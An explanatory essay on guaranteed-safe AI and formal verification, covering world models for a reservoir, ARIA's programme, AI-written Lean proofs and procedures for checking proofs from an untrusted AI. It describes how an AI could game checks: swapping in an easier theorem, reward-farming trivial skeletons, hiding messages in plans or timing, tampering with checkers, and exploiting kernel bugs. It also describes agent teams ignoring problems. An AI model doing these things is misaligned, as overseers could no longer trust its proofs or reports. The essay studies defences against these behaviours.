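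Reviewers can also compare models built in different ways. Suppose one model estimates floods from the river's past and another from rain, temperature and snow. Reviewers can search for the weather where the two estimates differ most. They might find that when warm rain falls on deep snow, the first model predicts 300,000 cubic metres an hour and the second 360,000. A hydrologist can investigate that case without reading either model in full. If the higher figure is right, the room needed for one storm rises from 2 metres to 3.2.

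Agreement between models is weaker evidence that they are right if they share a source of error. In the online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, a defender of the paper described a neural network that was meant to distinguish types of tank but learned to distinguish night from day. Several networks trained on the same photographs could easily learn the same shortcut. Two river models that rely on the same faulty gauge would likewise agree because of a shared error.

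### Proving safety for a set of models

If the reviewers cannot decide between two models, the proof can cover both. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish ordinary uncertainty, to which people can attach probabilities, from Knightian uncertainty, to which they cannot. A set of probability distributions, called a credal set, can represent both kinds. The verifier then has to show that the safety claim holds for every distribution in the set.

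Suppose there are five storms a year. One model gives each storm a 2% chance of being followed by another before the level has recovered, and a rival model gives 6%. If the storms are independent, the yearly chance of at least one such pair is about 10% in the first model and 27% in the second. If the set consists of these two models, a proof can show only that the chance is no higher than 27%. This bound is weaker, but it doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice between the models.

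Sets are also useful for modelling people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and very accurate. They suggest listing a range of possible actions and requiring the plan to be safe for all of them. The reservoir's model could assume that a maintenance worker might close the gate by hand at any time for up to an hour, so nobody would have to predict when or why the worker would do it.

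The difficulty is choosing how large to make the set. A set that is too small may not contain anything close to reality, while no useful plan will pass if the set is too large. A sceptic in the same discussion asked, "If we're conservative over a million models, how will we ever do anything?" A commenter on Dalrymple's draft observed that much of the plan depends on finding a set between these extremes, and that a small example ought to be possible if the idea works. Kolly and Segerie add that a set of models does not help with possibilities that nobody has thought of. If every model in the set has a clear spillway, a proof that holds for all of them does not cover the case where fallen trees block it.

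### Monitoring the assumptions

While the dam is running, the operator can also watch for signs that the model is wrong. A run-time monitor compares what happens with what the model predicts. When they differ by too much, a simpler backup takes over.

Suppose the reservoir's spillway is half blocked, although the model assumes it is clear, and a gauge upstream measures the inflow exactly. While the gate is fully open, the difference between the real level and the predicted one grows by 10 centimetres an hour. Each sensor reading may be wrong by up to 10 centimetres, so the change between two readings may be wrong by up to 20. The monitor checks once an hour and acts only if the measured difference is more than 20 centimetres, which sensor error alone cannot explain. But sensor error may also hide 20 centimetres of the real difference, so the monitor may not act until five hours have passed,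 when the real difference is 50 centimetres and the measured one is at least 30. It then opens a second outlet that can make up for the lost flow.

With this arrangement, the controller needs 2.5 metres of room for one storm instead of 4, because in the worst case the storm raises the level by 20 centimetres an hour for five hours and by 10 centimetres an hour for the remaining 15. But the operator has to build the outlet, and the proof now depends on the monitor and the upstream gauge.

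A backup can also make the main controller easier to verify. Nora Ammann describes such a design, called black-box simplex, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). An advanced controller may take any action from which the simple backup could still recover. Suppose the AI proposes to close the reservoir's gate for an hour. If a storm began in that hour, the water would rise by 30 centimetres while the gate was closed and by another 1.9 metres over the next 19 hours with it open. The system therefore allows the closure only if the water is more than 2.2 metres below the crest. Nobody has to analyse what the AI might do over a whole year, though the backup's own proof still relies on the limits on storms.

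Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest limiting how long an approval lasts. The operator could verify a plan for one week, using the latest forecast, and verify it again before the next. If verification failed, the system would have to move to a safe mode. Switching off is not safe for every system. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a moving car, and the same problem arises with a river, because the water keeps flowing.

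In a comment on Ammann's article, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, called run-time monitoring an excellent idea but said it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. That is a fair objection to the word "guarantee", but it is less persuasive against a theorem with stated conditions, because those conditions determine what the monitor should measure.

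### Giving one agent responsibility

In a scheme like Dalrymple's, many AI services would criticise each other's work, but adding more critics may not catch more errors. Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that teams of AI agents behaved less safely than single agents on software and consulting tasks. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less and were more likely to ignore problems or pass them on.

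Asking the agents to criticise each other did not reliably help, and neither did group chats, although the chats made teams behave more like single agents in one analysis. Naming one agent as the safety lead worked better, raising the safety score by about 26 percentage points over an ordinary team. The gain shrank to about 6 points when Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether a team tested its work, discovered the problem and fixed it, so the lead seems to have helped mainly by making sure that somebody did those three things.

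A written safety document helped in a different way, apparently by making the agents' individual decisions more cautious. Combining the document with a safety lead was the most reliable remedy.

This suggests assigning each assumption in a world model to a specific agent. At the reservoir, one agent might attack the claim that the spillway stays clear, and another the limits on storms. Without assignments, an agent that can see five other critics may reasonably expect one of them to check the trees. But the study did not involve world models, and a named agent may still be incompetent or dishonest, so the operator would want to plant some known errors and see whether the agent reports them.

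### Can anyone build adequate models?

The reservoir is an easy case, and critics doubt that the method extends much further. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs about the physical world will at best cover rough approximations of it over short periods. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software, so even perfect verification of the software would have left the other 80%.

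Dickson's harder example is a machine that makes DNA to order. Dickson says that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The model would also need detailed measurements of the body as a starting point. Mapping one millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 million gigabytes of data.

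Ammann replies that this confuses accuracy with precision. A model that predicts a temperature below 50 degrees can be right without giving the exact temperature. A proof needs a sound overapproximation, which is a model that allows everything that could happen and perhaps much that could not. To show that a virus cannot infect people, one could check whether any of its proteins can get it into a human cell, which involves only a tiny patch of the cell's surface. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it would not require simulating a body.

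This is a good answer to the claim that only a full simulation would be enough. But it doesn't fully answer Dickson's original question, because DNA can also do harm without a virus, for instance if someone inserts it directly into a person's cells. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper, replied to Hatfield-Dodds with a simpler proposal, in which a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences and the proof would show only that the machine cannot make any others. This is feasible because the board would make all the biological judgments.

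Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a more general objection in the discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues. Greenblatt called the plan for a readable model that predicts the world as well as the AI does "very likely to be totally unworkable", even with vast amounts of AI labour. Greenblatt also thinks that making the verifier cautious doesn't help much. Suppose an AI submits a program that may contain a security hole nobody knows about. If the model cannot distinguish this program from a safe one, a cautious verifier must reject both, so nobody could run any code. A model that can distinguish them may need to be nearly as intelligent as the AI.

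One defender replied that the model has to predict only the variables in the safety specification, just as engineers can show that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given size without modelling the Earth's climate. Greenblatt answered that predicting a few variables can be as hard as predicting everything, because almost anything may affect them. Greenblatt also pointed out that engineers can already verify bridges, and asked whether a new world model would let people check important things that they cannot check now. The defender thought a detailed model of the human body might do this for new drugs.

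Both are right, but about different problems. The reservoir's model can be small because water has to flow in to raise the level, and a single equation accounts for all the inflow, whatever its cause. Power grids have a similar balance between supply and demand. There is no comparable summary of the ways a message might mislead its readers. Ammann largely accepts this distinction. She recommends the approach for grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots or problems that depend on what particular people do.

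Even a narrow system can affect people in ways that its model leaves out. An AI might hide a message to its readers in the details of a plan. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the plan is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or none, which conveys at most one bit of information. A commenter pointed out that the AI might also send information through the time it takes to answer. As with the blocked spillway, the model leaves out something the real system can do.

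In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argued that a world model only moves the problem, since somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. Modeling and direct questioning overlap more than this suggests. Direct questioning should find threats like the hydrologist's fallen trees, and the formal model then lets people calculate how much room to leave for them. The model adds much less where nobody can do that calculation.

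Hatfield-Dodds called the programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Hatfield-Dodds also complained, in the comments on Ammann's article, that advocates cite well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important. Ammann's best answer is that secure software and infrastructure would limit the damage a hostile AI could do. This is a strong reason to verify such systems, but protecting the things an AI might attack is different from checking whatever plan it proposes.

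### ARIA's change of course

The largest attempt to provide one was the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was its first director. In 2025, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page described the aim as combining scientific world models with proofs to build a "gatekeeper" that reduced the risks of other AI systems. The programme planned to develop the modelling tools, train AI to use them and demonstrate the result in physical settings such as energy networks.

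In late 2025 the agency cancelled the AI training and moved the £18 million set aside for it to the tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought ordinary commercial development would soon supply many of the abilities the programme had meant to pay for.

The agency then dropped its planned second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus. ARIA said that rapid progress had disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, so demonstrating a safer way to deploy AI would achieve less than it had hoped. Ammann, who has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, gives a related reason in the programme's revised thesis (May 2026): international agreement on using gatekeepers now looks less likely, so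 the programme aims to make society more resilient.

None of these reasons is that world models proved impossible to build, but the change postpones the test that would best answer the critics. Existing projects on physical systems continue, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains whose team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of the processes. The agency has not said that any of these projects has produced a working system with a safety guarantee.

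The revised thesis puts more weight on auditing assumptions. As AI takes over the search for proofs, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". People will need to examine these specs and assumptions most carefully, so the programme is funding tools that show them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. It is also seeking tools that compare incoming observations with the model and report anomalies. These tools resemble the searches in Dalrymple's 2022 draft, but people now have a more explicit role in steering and auditing the work.

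For cybersecurity, ARIA is inviting teams to build software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. Teams will work in eight-week sprints and must state their assumptions, including what an attacker can do. A separate red team will then attack each system. This should give quicker feedback than a dam could, since a red team can try an unexpected attack at any time, while a dam's operator may wait decades for two great storms in succession. Ammann cites a precedent from an American military programme, in which verified software withstood sustained attacks by red teams on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter.

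## Proving subclaims by machine and joining them

Once people have settled what a claim means and what it assumes, an AI still has to prove it. A long proof is hard to write in one attempt, because Lean rejects it if any step is faulty. AI systems therefore break the proof into pieces, as in an argument tree, and have Lean check that the pieces fit together.

The AI usually begins with a proof in ordinary mathematical language. It then writes a proof skeleton, a Lean file that contains the theorem and several lemmas, which are smaller results that the theorem relies on. The skeleton proves the theorem from the lemmas, but in place of each lemma's own proof it has the keyword `sorry`, which makes Lean accept the lemma and print a warning. If Lean accepts the skeleton, the lemmas imply the theorem. The AI then proves the lemmas it can, splits the harder ones with skeletons of their own, and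 replaces any that turn out to be false.

### A skeleton with three lemmas

Suppose the theorem is that 24 divides the product of any four consecutive whole numbers, such as 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 = 1,680. An AI might argue informally that 4 divides the product and 6 divides the product, so 24 does too, since 4 × 6 = 24. The skeleton for this argument has three lemmas:

```lean
def P (n : ℕ) : ℕ := n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) * (n + 3)

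lemma four_dvd (n : ℕ) : 4 ∣ P n := by sorry
lemma six_dvd (n : ℕ) : 6 ∣ P n := by sorry
lemma combine (m : ℕ) (h4 : 4 ∣ m) (h6 : 6 ∣ m) : 24 ∣ m := by sorry

theorem divisible_by_24 (n : ℕ) : 24 ∣ P n :=
  combine (P n) (four_dvd n) (six_dvd n)
```

The last line, the joining step, applies `combine` to the product and uses the other two lemmas to satisfy the conditions of `combine`. Lean accepts this step, so separate agents can start work on the three lemmas.

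The agent working on `combine` will fail because the lemma is false. Both 4 and 6 divide 12, but 24 does not. Lean can confirm this counterexample, which saves the agent from searching for a proof that does not exist. The theorem is still true, so the AI only needs to find another way to prove it.

The AI repairs the argument by replacing 4 with 8 in `four_dvd` and `combine`, and Lean checks the joining step again. The new lemma is true because two of any four consecutive numbers are even and one of those two is a multiple of 4, so 8 divides the product of all four. The joining step now works because any number divisible by both 8 and 6 is divisible by 24. If an agent has already proved `six_dvd`, that proof is still valid. If the new lemma is too hard to prove, the AI can split it into cases for even and odd *n*.

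A lemma can also be true but too weak. If the AI had claimed only that 8 divides the product when *n* is even, Lean would have rejected the joining step, because the theorem also covers odd *n*. The joining step comes first so that no one spends days on a lemma that is too weak.

### What a checked joining step guarantees

The step from 4 and 6 to 24 is invalid, even though both subclaims and the conclusion are true. A judge who assessed the subclaims one at a time would approve both and might never consider whether they imply the conclusion. In Lean, the AI has to prove that step or state it as a lemma, and an agent that tries to prove the lemma will find the mistake. This removes one of the main weaknesses of informal decomposition, which is that true subclaims may not imply the conclusion.

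Lean also keeps the meaning of each term fixed. Every lemma that contains `P` uses the same definition of it, whereas in an informal argument "safe" might mean slightly different things in different subclaims. But if the shared definition is wrong, it is wrong in every lemma, and the joining step will still pass. The check also doesn't show that the theorem at the top faithfully states the original claim.

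A skeleton is weak evidence for a theorem while its lemmas remain unproved, because a false lemma can imply anything. A valid joining step may not even be progress, since an AI could write a skeleton whose only lemma restates the theorem, and Lean would accept it. This matters if an overseer rewards an AI for each accepted skeleton, or takes "98% of lemmas proved" to mean "98% finished", since the last lemma may contain all the difficulty.

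### Systems that prove lemmas recursively

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which DeepSeek released in 2025, was an influential early example. A large general model wrote the proof skeletons, a smaller model proved the lemmas, and the developers used the assembled proofs as training data. The largest version solved 47 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems in Lean, with up to 1,024 attempts at each. *Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) gives that result in a comparison where the best recent system solved 668.

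Their own system, Theo, formalizes research papers. One agent directs the others, which do all the writing. Before any of the proof is written in Lean, a critic reads the informal version and lists questions about it, such as whether a step needs an unstated condition. The agent that wrote the proof must answer them from the paper and revise the proof. Theo then decides whether to split a claim, based partly on how complicated its formal statement is and on whether the step is described as immediate in the paper or takes up a full section.

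When Theo splits a claim, it always proves the joining step before the lemmas. A program compares each finished proof with the original skeleton and rejects the proof if the lemma's statement has changed by even one character, so an agent can't succeed by proving something easier. An agent that fails has to report why. Theo then adds a lemma if a condition is missing, rewrites a lemma that is too weak or contradicts something else, or splits a claim that was harder than it looked.

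Lean cannot check whether Theo's new definitions are right, so Theo tests them by stating well-known facts about each concept and trying to prove them. For example, if the definition of a graph were wrong, some standard fact about graphs would probably be unprovable. Two AI models also compare the Lean code with the original text, directly and through back-translation. Before the comparison, Theo removes the comments from the code, because an AI wrote them and they could mislead the models.

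Theo solved all 32 PutnamBench problems that Soltani Moakhar and colleagues drew at random. It also formalized the main theorems of seven research papers, and human experts checked that the formal statements matched the papers. The work on the papers took about six months of a $200-a-month subscription, and the same usage would have cost $13,681 at per-token prices.

Theo found a counterexample to a lemma in one of these papers, which Pham presented at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Lean confirmed the counterexample, and experts agreed that the published proof had a gap. The paper's theorem may still be true. The paper used the lemma to prove an inequality, and Theo could not find another proof, so it assumed the inequality and proved everything else.

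*AIProver* leaves two questions to a judge: whether the theorem means the same as the original, and whether the proof follows the original argument. During training, an unfinished proof of the right theorem earns a reward of 0.5 out of 1, while a finished proof of the wrong theorem earns 0.3. Ranking the unfinished proof higher is sensible for oversight, because it is easy to see that a proof is unfinished, but noticing that the wrong theorem was proved takes careful reading.

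The training doesn't reward the prover for following the original argument, because the developers knew of no reliable way to check this automatically. The prover may therefore replace a bad argument with a good one, which would hide the flaw from anyone checking an AI's own reasoning.

Numina-Lean-Agent, an open-source system from early 2026, gives a general coding agent tools for searching Lean's library and checking proofs. The agent revises its proof until Lean accepts it or the agent meets an error it cannot resolve. According to *AIProver*, the system aims only for what Lean can check and leaves all questions about meaning to a judge. Even so, with Claude Code it correctly formalized 72.5% of a set of theorems, compared with 41.9% for Claude Code alone. AIProver with Claude Code reached 79.8%, at $1.55 an attempt instead of $2.03. AIProver's developers built the benchmark, so an independent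 comparison would be useful, but both systems did much better than Claude Code alone.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* = *c<sup>n</sup>* for any *n* greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, has twice had AI agents formalize a proof of the theorem.

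Anthropic explains that the early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The agents succeeded in August 2026 after moving to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the laboratory of some of the platform's builders, describes it as a unified tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. Each item in the tree is a "card" with one statement and, eventually, its proof. Lean checks the proof using only the statements of the cards directly below it, so an agent can work on one card without waiting for the proofs beneath it. The platform also keeps a plain-language description of each card, which helps agents find results they can reuse.

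According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, humans wrote the one-line statement of the final theorem and occasionally suggested priorities. Dozens of Claude agents wrote, reviewed and proved all the other statements. The run took 11 days and about six billion output tokens. The final proof uses 29,511 theorems and has about 13 million lines of Lean.

Agents usually checked whether each other's statements were true before anyone tried to prove them. These reviews caught several false statements but missed others. On the last morning, a reviewer approved a false lemma, and another agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the reviewer had only reasoned about. That evening, an agent objected to a second lemma, and the reviewer who had approved it found its own mistake, a term cancelled on the wrong side of an equation. Lean would have rejected any proof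 of either lemma, so the reviews mainly saved time. An overseer cannot rely on Lean to catch a false lemma that nobody intends to prove.

The agents were also poor at judging how hard a lemma would be. One agent estimated that a lemma would take days, but another saw that it depended on Ribet's theorem, one of the deepest results in the proof, for which the plan allowed months. Another step was estimated to take weeks but took just over two hours, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the difficult part.

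Prove2Me marked the theorem as proved, but the agents treated this check as incomplete because the platform had checked each card separately. If two cards relied on each other, both could pass even if neither was true. The team therefore recompiled every card outside the platform and then built the whole tree as one Lean project. The build would have failed if any `sorry` or extra axiom had remained.

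Nobody has refereed the thousands of intermediate definitions as mathematics. A strange definition might make that part of the proof harder to reuse, but it cannot change what the final theorem means, because the theorem's statement mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers. The project also derives the version in Mathlib. But its documentation warns against citing its intermediate versions of Ribet's theorem and several other famous results as the general theorems, because they cover only the cases the proof needs. Someone who takes a lemma from such a tree has to check its statement again, even if the tree as a whole is sound.

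Working on separate cards also produced a lot of repetition. About a fifth of the lines in the proof files are copied word for word from elsewhere in the tree, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a human effort to formalize the theorem, told Anthropic that the result was still robust enough to build on. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports his view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about what formalization can now do.

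The second run used 1,000 agents and took 28.7 hours. Martin and colleagues (2026) report in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that it needed a third as many output tokens as the first run and produced a proof one-seventh as long. No researcher directed the work, and the agents used ordinary programming tools and a shared database instead of Prove2Me. However, Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove (the final theorem and 59 milestones), the definitions those statements used, and 47 lemmas that the earlier run had proved. The upper part of the skeleton was therefore in place before the run began, which probably accounts for some of the improvement.

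One agent led the team and assigned work to the other 999. A Russian news report, *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), describes how the plan changed. After about 27 minutes the team had proved three statements. The leader postponed 47 that the helpers considered too hard and moved almost everyone to the other ten, which took about 70 minutes. The hardest statement was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which one agent had given less than a 1% chance of being completed. About 750 agents eventually worked on it and split it into a tree of 2,418 subtasks up to ten levels deep. They finished it after 28.4 hours, and Lean confirmed the final theorem 18 minutes later.

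### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Performing two in succession gives another member of the collection, and each can be undone. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification theorem lists them: the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups, sixteen families called groups of Lie type, and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups.

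The original proof was a decomposition whose steps people judged. About 100 mathematicians wrote it in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. They announced that it was complete in 1983, but closing a remaining gap took another 1,221 pages, published in 2004.

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a complete Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups. The company says in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, producing about 43.1 million lines. They first gave the agents a blueprint with 108 milestones. The Chinese report *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (虎嗅网, 2026) says the system divided these into about 380 smaller tasks. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, provides a public map of the blueprint that shows which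 statements came from each of 139 papers and books, so group theorists can compare the formal statements with their sources.

Most of the problems found in the published proof were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions. But Axiom counted 34 more serious points where the formal proof had to depart from the literature. The worst concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the main results the classification depends on. Walter's 1986 proof of it relied on a claim that is false for PSL₂(49), a group built from two-by-two matrices over a number system with 49 elements. Axiom worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon on a repair, which uses a new theorem and some of Solomon's work from 1976.

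The classification survived all of this. The experts had been right about the conclusion for decades, even though some steps they accepted were wrong. That is encouraging for people who have to rely on expert judgement of a large argument, but less so for anyone relying on a single step from the middle, as an AI might when it cites an old paper.

Definitions need more careful review here than they do for Fermat's Last Theorem. The final statement mentions every family and every sporadic group, so a mistake in defining any of them would change the theorem's meaning. Lean would not flag a group with the right name but the wrong structure as long as the proof still went through, so a specialist has to check the definitions.

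### Listing what nobody has proved

The proofs of the classification and Fermat's Last Theorem rest only on the standard axioms of mathematics. But most arguments used to oversee AI will be mixed trees like the one for the reservoir, in which a machine has proved some subclaims and people have measured, cited or assumed others.

An author can put an unproved claim into Lean as a hypothesis of the theorem or as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. The command `#print axioms` lists only the axioms that a theorem's proof uses, directly or through other results, so the author doesn't have to keep track of them.

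The list is helpful only if the axioms are specific. For the skeleton about 24, it would contain `sorryAx`, the general axiom behind `sorry`, but would not identify the three unproved lemmas. van Doorn (2019), in *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, wrote a Lean statement of the classification long before there was a Lean proof. He allowed himself one axiom, called `omitted`, which asserts that any proposition whatever is true. That was a reasonable way to write down statements without their proofs, but a list that contains only `omitted` would not help someone trying to find out what is missing. It is better to give each unproved claim its own axiom, with a name and a note of what supports it. For the reservoir, the list might look like this:

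| Unproved claim | Kind | What a reviewer should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Inflows stay within *Q* | Judged | River records and a hydrologist's assessment |
| Sensor error stays within *e* | Measured | Measurements that include icy weather |
| A theorem from a published paper | Cited | The paper, and a comparison of its theorem with the Lean version |
| A lemma about two storms in succession | Unfinished | A proof |

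Theo produces lists of this kind for research papers. When a paper cites an earlier result, Theo may add that result as an axiom, and its judges compare the axiom with the cited source. Of the seven papers, two needed no extra axioms and the other five needed one to three each. If someone later formalizes a cited paper, the proved theorem can replace the axiom.

The number of axioms is a poor measure of how far to trust a paper's result, though it may be an honest measure of how self-contained the paper is, as Soltani Moakhar and colleagues say. Their formalization of a recent proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem in graph theory, has three extra axioms, all of them classical theorems. Pham's paper has only one, but a reviewer should worry much more about it, because it is the inequality whose published proof turned out to be wrong.

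Numerical evidence is harder to classify. One of the seven papers uses a calculation to support the claim that a certain bound always increases, but does not prove it. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues cautiously left this claim out of the formal theorems instead of adding it as an axiom. They could do so because the other theorems did not need it. The reservoir's operator cannot leave out claims about rain in the same way, because the operator's conclusion depends on them.

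The command also omits some assumptions. It lists axioms but not hypotheses, which are part of the theorem's statement, so a reviewer needs to see both. It does not list assumptions built into the model either, such as the earlier one that the reservoir's gate never jams.

Axioms that look reasonable separately may also contradict each other. Suppose one agent studies the dry season and adds the axiom that inflow never exceeds 50,000 cubic metres an hour. Another studies floods and adds the axiom that a storm will bring 300,000. Each has good evidence, but the first didn't limit its axiom to the dry season. Lean can prove anything from a contradiction, including that the dam is safe with the water one centimetre below the crest. Judges who each examine one axiom could easily miss the contradiction, so an adversary should try to prove that 0 = 1 from the whole list.

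## Accepting a proof from an untrusted AI

People who write Lean proofs for their own use usually look for the blue check marks that Lean displays beside a theorem once its kernel has accepted the proof. According to Lean's reference manual, those marks are enough if the people who wrote the proof and its libraries are honest. But the manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious and recommends stricter checks for them.

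A Lean file can contain programs as well as mathematics. Authors can write their own tactics, which are programs that Lean runs while it compiles the file. A hostile file can therefore change how Lean interprets the theorem, or tamper with the computer that checks the proof.

### The procedure

Suppose an AI offers a proof that 24 divides the product of any four consecutive whole numbers. A careful recipient would take these steps:

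1. Write the theorem in a separate file before opening the AI's work, using only trusted libraries and leaving `sorry` in place of the proof. The AI then cannot substitute an easier theorem.
2. Have a program compare the AI's theorem with the one in that file, including every definition the theorem uses. This catches a proof that covers only even numbers. It also catches a file that gives the divisibility sign a new meaning, so that the theorem looks right but is about something else.
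3. List the axioms and placeholders behind the proof. This catches unfinished lemmas and any axiom the AI added.
4. Read any new definition that affects what the theorem means. This catches definitions that make the theorem trivial.
5. Compile the AI's files in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and check an exported copy of the proof outside it. This stops the files from tampering with the checker.
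6. Check the exported proof again with a kernel that other people wrote independently. This catches most bugs in the first kernel.

The sandbox has to be ready before anyone compiles the AI's file, so in practice the comparison and the list of axioms come from the exported copy.

Lean's *Comparator* automates most of this. It compiles both files in a sandbox and exports the results as plain data, which cannot run any code. It then compares the theorems, rejects any axiom the user has not permitted, and passes the proof to Lean's kernel. The user can also have it run nanoda, a kernel Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

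Listing the axioms would have caught a real failure. In an online discussion that Rute (2025) began with *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Niels Voss recalls that some of the proofs published with DeepSeek-Prover-V2 were unfinished and therefore invalid, but a bug in an old version of Lean had hidden the warning. The list also shows whether a proof relies on native evaluation, in which Lean runs compiled code and trusts the result. Other kernels cannot check such a proof because they do not have Lean's compiler. When the AI company Harmonic used native evaluation in its solutions to problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Kim Morrison had to review the uses by hand and concluded that they were fine.

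It is most important for a human to read new definitions when the question leaves something for the AI to fill in. Suppose the question is whether the Riemann Hypothesis is true. The trusted file has a blank for the answer and requires a proof that the hypothesis holds exactly when the answer does. The file's author expects "true" or "false", but the AI could fill in the Riemann Hypothesis itself. It would then only have to prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself, and Comparator would accept that.

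Comparator also assumes that the recipient has never compiled the AI's file outside the sandbox, because doing so could have let the file alter the trusted theorem. Alexeev and Rute (2025) doubted that users would meet such conditions. Alexeev often works on a solution for a long time before finishing it, so he has probably compiled it already. This objection is reasonable for a mathematician checking his own work, but someone checking an untrusted AI can avoid the problem by using a separate, clean computer.

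### What people still have to trust

Even a proof that passes every check depends on things that nobody has checked. Lean's logic could be inconsistent, in which case even a correct kernel would accept proofs of false theorems. The kernel could also implement the logic incorrectly. A definition in the trusted library might be wrong, or someone might have altered the recipient's copy of it. The sandbox could have a security flaw, and a fault in Comparator, the operating system or the hardware could turn a rejection into an acceptance. The person who wrote or read the trusted theorem may also have misunderstood the claim.

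Running the check on many computers guards against faulty hardware and local tampering, and running several kernels guards against kernel bugs. Neither helps if the statement of the trusted theorem is wrong. In Rute's discussion, Boris Alexeev called this the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat. The main defence is to test the statement on concrete cases before anyone proves it.

### Bugs in the kernel

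For many years people found very few bugs that could make Lean accept a false theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, the Lean developer Breitner (2026) says this changed in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. Patrick Hulin, with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, found one that could make the kernel accept any theorem, and Lean's developers fixed it on 22 July. However, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that the attack needed hostile code running in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect Comparator.

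On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. The disproof contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a recent version of nanoda accepted it. But it was invalid, because it relied on a bug in Lean's kernel, which was missing a check. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the bug could also get a false proof past Comparator.

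Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. The developers had a fix an hour later. According to their account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the second kernel, nanoda, did not have the same bug. However, the week-old version that accepted the proof had an unrelated one, which had since been repaired. The developers conclude that checking with a second kernel still works as long as both kernels are up to date. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda.

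The Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual argument for using several kernels, which is that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. This is persuasive for honest mistakes, but an adversary doesn't need a shared bug, because one proof can exploit a different bug in each kernel.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have found such bugs in many proof assistants besides Lean, including Isabelle.

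### More kernels, and kernels with proofs

One response is to write more kernels. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes the first complete alternative to the official one. It is 20% to 50% slower but can check all of Mathlib, and Carneiro found a bug in the official kernel while writing it. But a second kernel adds much less protection where its author has copied the first. Lean4lean also had the bug behind the Collatz disproof, because its code for that part was translated from the official kernel's.

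Breitner set up a public test site, the Lean Kernel Arena, in January 2026. It had five checkers in February and 36 by late November, written in languages as varied as Haskell and COBOL. The official Lean kernel rejects all 97 of the invalid proofs in the tests, while a few of the other checkers still accept some. A checker that passes avoids the known mistakes, but it may make others that nobody has thought to test. Developers of new kernels also have no clear specification to follow. Breitner (2026), in *Lean Kernel Arena*, asks whether the specification is whatever the official kernel does. If it is, a developer who follows it faithfully could copy an error.

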